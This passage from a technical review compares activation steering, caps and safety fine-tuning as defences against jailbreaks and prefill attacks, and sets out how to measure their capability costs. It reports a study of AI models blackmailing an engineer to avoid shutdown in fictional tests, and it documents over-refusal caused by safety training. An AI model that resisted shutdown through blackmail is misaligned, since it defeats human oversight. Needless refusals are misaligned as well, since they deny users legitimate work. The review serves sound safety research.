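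| Model and steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original, 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original, 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS, 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS, 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| LoRA safety training, no steering | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |

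At an equal prefill success rate of 74%, KTS scored half a point higher than plain steering on MT-Bench. On jailbreaks, KTS at a strength of 0.5 matched plain steering at 0.75, and its MT-Bench lead at those strengths was 1.76 points. The equal-harm rule can therefore give different results for different attacks, so a developer should apply it to each kind separately.

LoRA safety training stopped more jailbreaks than either kind of steering and barely lowered the MT-Bench score. Its prefill result is harder to compare because the test used only 50 requests, giving a standard error of about 6 points. Stickland and colleagues concluded that steering is useful in addition to fine-tuning rather than as a replacement for it. When they merged the KTS and LoRA weights and added light steering, jailbreaks succeeded 13.5% of the time and prefill attacks 76%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.30.

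The cautious system prompt scored worst on MT-Bench because the model refused too many harmless requests. In the later Gemma experiments, prompting had the best trade-off for adding a topic, but that doesn't seem to make it the best way to prevent harm.

### Side effects of safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning can cause severe over-refusal. *Steer2Edit* (2026) fine-tuned several models on a small set of safety examples. Full fine-tuning made them refuse more harmful requests, but it often made them refuse harmless ones too, and their performance on other tasks fell sharply, especially for Mistral. A rank-1 LoRA trained on the same examples changed very little. Neither result shows how much over-refusal or capability loss would accompany a moderate gain in safety.

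The mix of training examples may explain some of the difference from Stickland and colleagues' LoRA, which kept its MT-Bench score. Half of their training data came from ordinary conversations, whereas a model trained only on requests it should refuse can fit its data perfectly by refusing everything.

In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), the general performance of Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as its LoRA training set grew. The paper's own method, which steers the queries that attention modules use to look up relevant tokens, had a larger effect than LoRA at every training-set size. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since this one comes from the paper that proposes the method.

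Safety training can cause the most over-refusal where refusals do the most harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models fine-tuned for safety are especially likely to refuse defensive security work, such as analysing malware or making a system harder to attack. A general test of harmless requests could easily include too few defensive security requests to reveal the problem.

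Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional adapters allow a rough comparison between changing weights and editing activations on a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B. The LoRA version lost much more coding ability than the activation version for a similar rise in over-refusal on XSTest, but the two weren't matched for harm reduction.

Fine-tuning can also improve a safety score without making the model much safer in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives the results of further training Claude Sonnet 4.

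| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful actions in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with better reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated harmful actions on the test but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice examples resemble the test much less, because a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. They worked as well on the test with far less data and gave the best overall result on an automated audit.

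The quality of the reasoning in the examples mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution more closely, and without this step the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of 1%.

When applying the equal-harm rule, a harm test that resembles one method's training data will make that method seem more protective than it is. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data resembling the test also makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. The same caution applies when a developer sets a cap's threshold using the jailbreaks later used to test it. Both methods need to be tested on attacks that were not used to build them.

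Narrow training can also have broad harmful effects, known as emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, sometimes give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can do this too. On selected prompts, a steered Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers where a version fine-tuned on insecure code refused. Because the prompts were selected, these examples can't show which method causes the problem more often, but they are a reason not to assume that steering has narrow effects because it only adds a vector.

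### The methods side by side

The side effects in the next table come from experiments that reduced harm by different amounts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "Unknown" marks side effects that researchers don't appear to have measured. The clamp row describes holding a feature at a high value without a gate, which is a detector that decides when to apply the edit. Adding a gate can make any of the activation edits more selective.

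| Method | When it acts | Capability cost | Over-refusal | Calibration | How to undo it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | Equally on every token | Often small at low strength, severe at high strength | Can be severe when steering towards refusal | Can improve or get worse | Switch it off, even for a single request | Strong that costs rise with strength; few comparisons at equal harm |
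| Cap along a direction | Only on tokens past the threshold | No clear loss on the tasks tested | Unknown | Unknown | Switch it off | Limited: few models and directions |
| Feature clamp | On every token, most where the feature is weak | Often severe | Often severe for refusal features | Unknown | Switch it off | Moderate: mostly small models from 2024 |
| Direction removal | On every token with a component along the direction | Little on multiple-choice tests, more on long reasoning | Falls when the direction controls refusal; otherwise unknown | Stated confidence can rise or fall | Switch it off, or restore the old weights | Moderate: several models, mostly the refusal direction |
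| Safety fine-tuning | Can learn when to act | From almost none to severe, depending on the data | Often rises, especially with small safety sets | Unknown | Restore the old weights or detach the LoRA | Strong that side effects occur; weak on their size at equal harm |

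## How to measure the damage

Ordinary tests could fill most of the gaps in that table. But when many settings are tried, the best score is probably due partly to luck, as with the floor on the Assistant Axis. In November 2026, Deepanshu Raj tested a way to deal with this in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The experiments use additive steering, so their figures don't apply to caps or clamps, but the procedure does, with some additions.

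### Choosing a setting under a capability budget

A capability budget is the largest loss on chosen benchmarks that a developer will accept. Raj set budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. The experiment covered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). It also covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to keep running, preferring immediate rewards and cooperating with other AIs. Raj computed each direction as a difference of averages, then took four steps:

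1. Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. Raj steered at every layer in both directions, tried more strengths at the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest combined effect.
2. Choose the strength under the budget. At each strength, Raj compared steered and unsteered answers to about 1,500 questions per benchmark and computed a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of this interval stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behaviour, which could be zero.
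3. Freeze the layer and the strength.
4. Test the frozen edit on new examples of the behaviour and new benchmark questions. It survives if the interval for its behavioural effect lies above zero and the lower end of every capability interval is still within the budget. An edit that fails gets no second attempt.

The rule is strict because it uses the lower end of the interval. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.5 points, with an interval for the change from −2.1 to +1.1. The edit fails a 1-point budget because a loss of 2.1 points is still plausible, but it passes a 3-point budget.

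The loss on each benchmark has to stay within the budget separately, so that a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. This matters because the benchmark closest to exceeding the budget was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag in the other models. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores as a side effect, and that reversing the steering direction removed or reversed those gains.

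Keeping capability scores out of the first step makes the result less dependent on luck. But this procedure would never select a nearby layer with a slightly weaker effect on behaviour, even if using that layer would reduce capability much less.

For a cap, the developer would choose the direction and layers in the first step and the threshold in the second, with no cap as one option. The candidate thresholds could include percentiles measured on ordinary text and the midpoint between the tails of the wanted and unwanted distributions, which is the rule Kutsyk and Zieliński used.

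The frozen setting should be exactly the one the developer will deploy, because effects don't always change smoothly between settings. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) gives an extreme example from LlavaGuard, a model that screens images. A classifier reading the model's features labelled at least 99% of harmless samples as harmless when 4 or 8 SAE features were clamped, but labelled all of them as explicit when 1 or 16 were clamped.

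### Which edits survived

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases at each budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Survived both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour were highly repeatable. Across the 109 distinct edits, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

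Edits chosen under the 3-point budget also did damage that the three benchmarks didn't measure. On average, they raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, by 6.6% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 10.2 points. Stronger edits generally raised perplexity more.

The GSM8K figure is imprecise because Raj used only 64 problems. If an edit changed 20% of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the 95% interval for a single case would be about ±11 points. Only 14 of the 56 cases had an interval entirely below zero, so most of the individual drops could be noise. Chance alone would produce one or two such cases, so the loss is probably real for some edits. But all 56 cases used the same 64 problems, so the average is less precise than an average of 56 independent measurements would be.

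### How many questions a budget needs

An edit can turn right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a 2024 study of compressed models, calls both kinds of change flips, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) recommends reporting them alongside accuracy. If a share f of n answers flips, equally often in each direction, accuracy doesn't change on average, and the standard error of the measured change is

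√(f/n).

For f = 10% and n = 1,500, the standard error is 0.82 points, so the 95% interval is about ±1.6 points. That is too wide to reliably show that an edit loses less than 1 point. An edit with no real loss would pass this test only if it scored at least 0.6 points better than the unedited model, which would happen 23% of the time. If the allowed loss were 3 points, the same edit would pass 96% of the time.

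Part of the rise in survival from 37.5% to 72.7% may therefore reflect the number of questions rather than any difference in damage. Raj also cautions that low survival at 1 point may partly come from conservative intervals, so the result does not show that 62.5% of those edits caused a drop of more than a point.

The formula assumes a paired comparison, in which both versions of the model answer the same questions and the developer compares their results question by question. Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of ±3.3 points at 70% accuracy, about twice as wide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for this reason, and it requires nothing extra.

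Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

n = f × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²,

where m is the budget as a fraction, so 0.01 for 1 point. The first number sets a 5% risk of passing an edit whose true loss equals the budget. The second gives an edit with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. This is slightly more lenient than using the lower end of a 95% interval.

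| Answers that flip | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 | 340 | 120 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 690 | 250 |
| 20% | 12,370 | 1,370 | 490 |

Singh proposes the formula for claims that two models are equivalent, which require one test to rule out a loss and another to rule out a gain. Under the formula, each test has a 20% chance of failing, so the chance of passing both is only about 60%. A capability budget limits only losses, so it needs one test, and the 80% chance of passing is correct.

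The table covers only edits that cause no true loss. If an edit really lowers the score by half a point, the gap between the true loss and a 1-point budget is half as large, so the developer needs four times as many questions, or nearly 25,000 when 10% of answers flip.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the median flip rate was 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on the much harder GPQA, so MMLU needs about three times as many questions. Flip rates under activation edits may be quite different, so a developer should estimate them in a pilot run.

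In the same collection, accuracy scores missed many of the differences between models. The median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so repeating a question many times doesn't replace having more questions. For example, 50 attempts at each of 30 competition problems don't amount to 1,500 independent results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, notes that standard errors can be more than three times as large once they account for this correlation.

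### Checking the test itself

Changes in the testing software can look like damage. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final number from the same set of a model's GSM8K answers, measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself, where the true difference is zero, and includes changes with known effects, which a working test should detect. To apply both checks to a cap, a developer could first run the full editing code with a threshold that no activation reaches, then use a feature clamp strong enough to ruin arithmetic. If the measured score drops 2 points under the harmless cap, the developer has found a software problem. If it doesn't drop under the clamp, the test is too weak.

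### Matched controls

A developer also needs to know whether an effect depends on the chosen direction, or whether any similar disturbance would have produced it. Raj compared each of the 109 edits with 20 directions of each of these kinds:

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | Draw a direction at random and push equally far along it | Any push of this size has the effect |
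| Shuffled labels | Swap the two sides of each example pair at random, then recompute the direction and match its length | The recipe or the example texts have the effect, whatever the labels |
| Random direction, same output change | Adjust the push until it changes predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit does | Any edit this disruptive has the effect |

The output change in the last row is the KL divergence between the original and steered next-token probabilities. Raj adjusted each random push until its divergence was within 10% of the real edit's.

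All three kinds of control had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real directions. Random edits have effects in both directions that cancel out on average, so comparing the real edit with its strongest controls is more informative. The real edit exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 96% of cases when the controls were random directions of the same length, 84% when they were matched for output change, and 72% when they used shuffled labels. These percentiles are rough because there were only 20 controls per case.

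Shuffled labels are a tough control because they can produce directions close to the real one. If every pair of examples differed by the same vector, shuffling could only flip its sign, so after rescaling every control would be the real direction or its opposite. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this overlap for a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. A quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, while random directions stayed close to 0. Only four shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. An edit that fails to beat shuffled labels may therefore have been compared with a near copy of itself, so developers should report the cosines along with the result.

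Luo and colleagues match pushes by output change instead of length because pushes of equal length can alter a model's predictions by very different amounts. Random directions came closer to the real direction's effect when matched this way than when matched by length. The real direction's effect was 4.23, and 5% of random ones reached 2.35 or more.

These experiments used controls to check the intended effect, and a developer can run the same controls on the capability tests. If a random edit that changes the output by the same amount lowers accuracy as much as the chosen edit, the loss comes from general disruption, and the obvious remedy is a weaker edit. If the random edit lowers accuracy much less, the chosen direction probably overlaps with something the task needs, and a different direction might help.

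Matched controls are harder to build for hard limits, because capping a random direction, like removing one, may barely change the activations. Luo and colleagues also drew controls from the eight directions along which activations vary most, which would suit a cap better. The developer could set each control's threshold so that it acts on the same share of tokens as the real cap, then check that both change the output by a similar amount.

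### How often a limit acts on harmless text

For a cap, the most useful extra measurement is the firing rate, which is the share of tokens in harmless text that the cap moves. It is also one of the easiest to compute. For a ceiling at t, it is the share of tokens whose projection p is greater than t. The developer should report it with the average distance moved, p − t, over those tokens alone. In the earlier example with projections of 2, 4, 5 and 9, a ceiling at 6 has a firing rate of 25% and moves the affected token by 3.

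The developer needs both numbers because an average over all tokens, like the one Meek and colleagues used, can be the same for rare large edits and frequent small ones. If the cap covers several layers, the developer should measure each layer with the cap active at all of them, since an edit at one layer changes how often the cap acts at the next.

A cap that changes activations at only a small share of tokens can still affect most answers. If it affected 1% of tokens, each independently of the others, about 99% of 500-token answers would contain at least one affected token. In practice, affected tokens probably cluster in particular passages, which would lower this figure, so the share of answers affected needs to be measured separately.

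The share of questions on which a cap acts also limits how much damage it can do. If the cap never acts while the model reads a question or answers it, the activations and answer probabilities are the same as in the unedited model. Suppose the cap acts on only 2% of benchmark questions and the model always picks its most probable token. At most 2% of answers can change, so accuracy can't fall by more than 2 points. Confirming that accuracy falls by at most 1 point would then take about 1,240 questions instead of 6,180. The developer can measure how often the cap acts on ordinary user messages, because this doesn't require an answer key.

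This argument helps little when the cap is strict. The floor on the Assistant Axis was close to the average projection of default answers, and a floor at that level probably takes effect at some point in almost every long answer.

An evaluation should report firing rates separately for each kind of text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) does this for a detector of harmful prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector wrongly flagged 5.3% of general instructions, 0.4% of MMLU questions and no arithmetic or coding prompts. The average over seven tasks was 1.2%, which would lead a developer of a general assistant to expect too few false alarms.

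The harmless text must also resemble what users will send. Sheng and colleagues check this by measuring coverage, the fraction of a new activation's squared length that lies along the main directions of the harmless text used to build the edit. If an activation has length 10 and its component along those directions has length 9, the coverage is 0.81. For a cap along one direction, it is more direct to compare the distribution of projections onto that direction for the harmless text with the distribution for users' text.

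Other hard limits need small changes to this measurement. Direction removal and plain clamps act on nearly every token, so only the distance they move the activations is informative. For a gated edit, the most important figure is how often the gate opens on harmless prompts. For a norm cap, the developer should count first tokens and punctuation separately, because their activations can be very large in normal use.

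### How much the output changes

A developer can measure how the limits change the model's predictions by running it with and without them on the same fixed text and comparing the next-token probabilities at each position. If each version wrote its own text, the probabilities would not be comparable after the first different word, because the two versions would be continuing different sentences.

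The usual measure is the KL divergence between the steered and original models' next-token distributions, averaged over positions. In the earlier example, the steered model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the original gave them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.22 with the steered model first and 0.19 with the original first, so a report has to state the order.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |p − q|, which is 0.3 in this example. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared total variation and KL divergence with the share of positions where the model's top choice changed. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, that share was usually close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The relation between KL divergence and changed choices varied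 fourfold across models and texts.

Average KL divergence could be particularly misleading when comparing a cap with additive steering. For small changes, total variation grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Suppose steering produces a divergence of 0.001 at every token, while a cap produces 0.1 at one token in a hundred and none elsewhere. Both average 0.001, but the average total variation is about ten times as large for steering because it spreads the change over every token. Reporting the 99th percentile across tokens alongside the average would show the difference.

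Felicio didn't cap activations in any of the altered models, so the ratio near 1 still needs to be checked in models with caps. Neither measure shows whether a changed choice is worse than the original, so they can't replace capability tests.

### Tests outside the budget

The damage on GSM8K shows why a developer needs tests that weren't used in the selection. Measuring how similar the directions are can't replace such tests, because Ong and colleagues found that similarity predicts side effects poorly.

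Tests of long reasoning and coding should let the model write full solutions and count unfinished answers as failures. Raj ran 288 open-ended tests of the frozen edits, each with one answer steered in each direction and one unsteered. In 12 of them, all in Llama 3.1, an answer still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded these tests before scoring behaviour, which keeps the comparison balanced, but a study of damage should include them. Effects on multiple-choice questions also may not carry over to open-ended answers. In Raj's open-ended tests, steering towards refusal gave an average refusal score of 2.51 out of 4, slightly below the unsteered 2.62.

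Developers should record the number of tool calls as well as the result. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that adding a direction made models use tools less. This seemed to remove many redundant calls in mathematics, but performance dropped more on questions about time and on working out what a user wanted. Removing the direction increased tool use, and results got worse in most settings.

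Evaluators need to measure how often the limit takes effect in each language separately, because a threshold that suits English may act on most ordinary text in another language. To measure calibration, they need both expected calibration error and the Brier score.

Over-refusal tests should include harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones the edit targets. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 harmful prompts that models had answered, each expanded into 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Five neighbours keep the structure of the request and five reuse its alarming words. For a request to silence a pistol with common tools, a neighbour might ask how to silence a squeaky door with the same tools, or why silencers are restricted. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, including CAST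 and AlphaSteer, and found that a model's MMLU score could stay nearly unchanged while the model refused many more of the harmless neighbours. Developers should also test the unedited model on the harmless neighbours, since it may already refuse some.

Finally, the frozen edit has to keep working when prompts change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the steering strength once, then adds role-play instructions to the prompts, translates them or encodes them. In Llama-2-7B, steering raised a hallucination-control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the steered model scored only 0.67 with a role-play instruction. Retuning the edit for each kind of prompt would hide this weakness.

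### A reporting checklist

Singh proposes five items for any claim that a changed model is as good as the original: a margin set in advance, a paired test, the flip rate, the required sample size and the individual answers. A report on a hard limit should add the details of the edit and its effects on harmless text:

- The formula, direction, layers, token positions and threshold, and the data that set them.
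- The capability budget for each benchmark, fixed before testing.
- Held-out results for the frozen setting, including settings that failed.
- Changes in accuracy with paired intervals, flip rates, and the number of questions used and needed.
- The firing rate on harmless text, the distance moved and the share of answers affected, for each task and language.
- KL divergence and total variation on a named text.
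- Results for matched controls and for the unedited model compared with itself.
- Long reasoning, coding and tool use, with unfinished answers counted as failures.
- Calibration, and refusals of harmless requests close to the target.
- The individual answers, so that others can check the figures.
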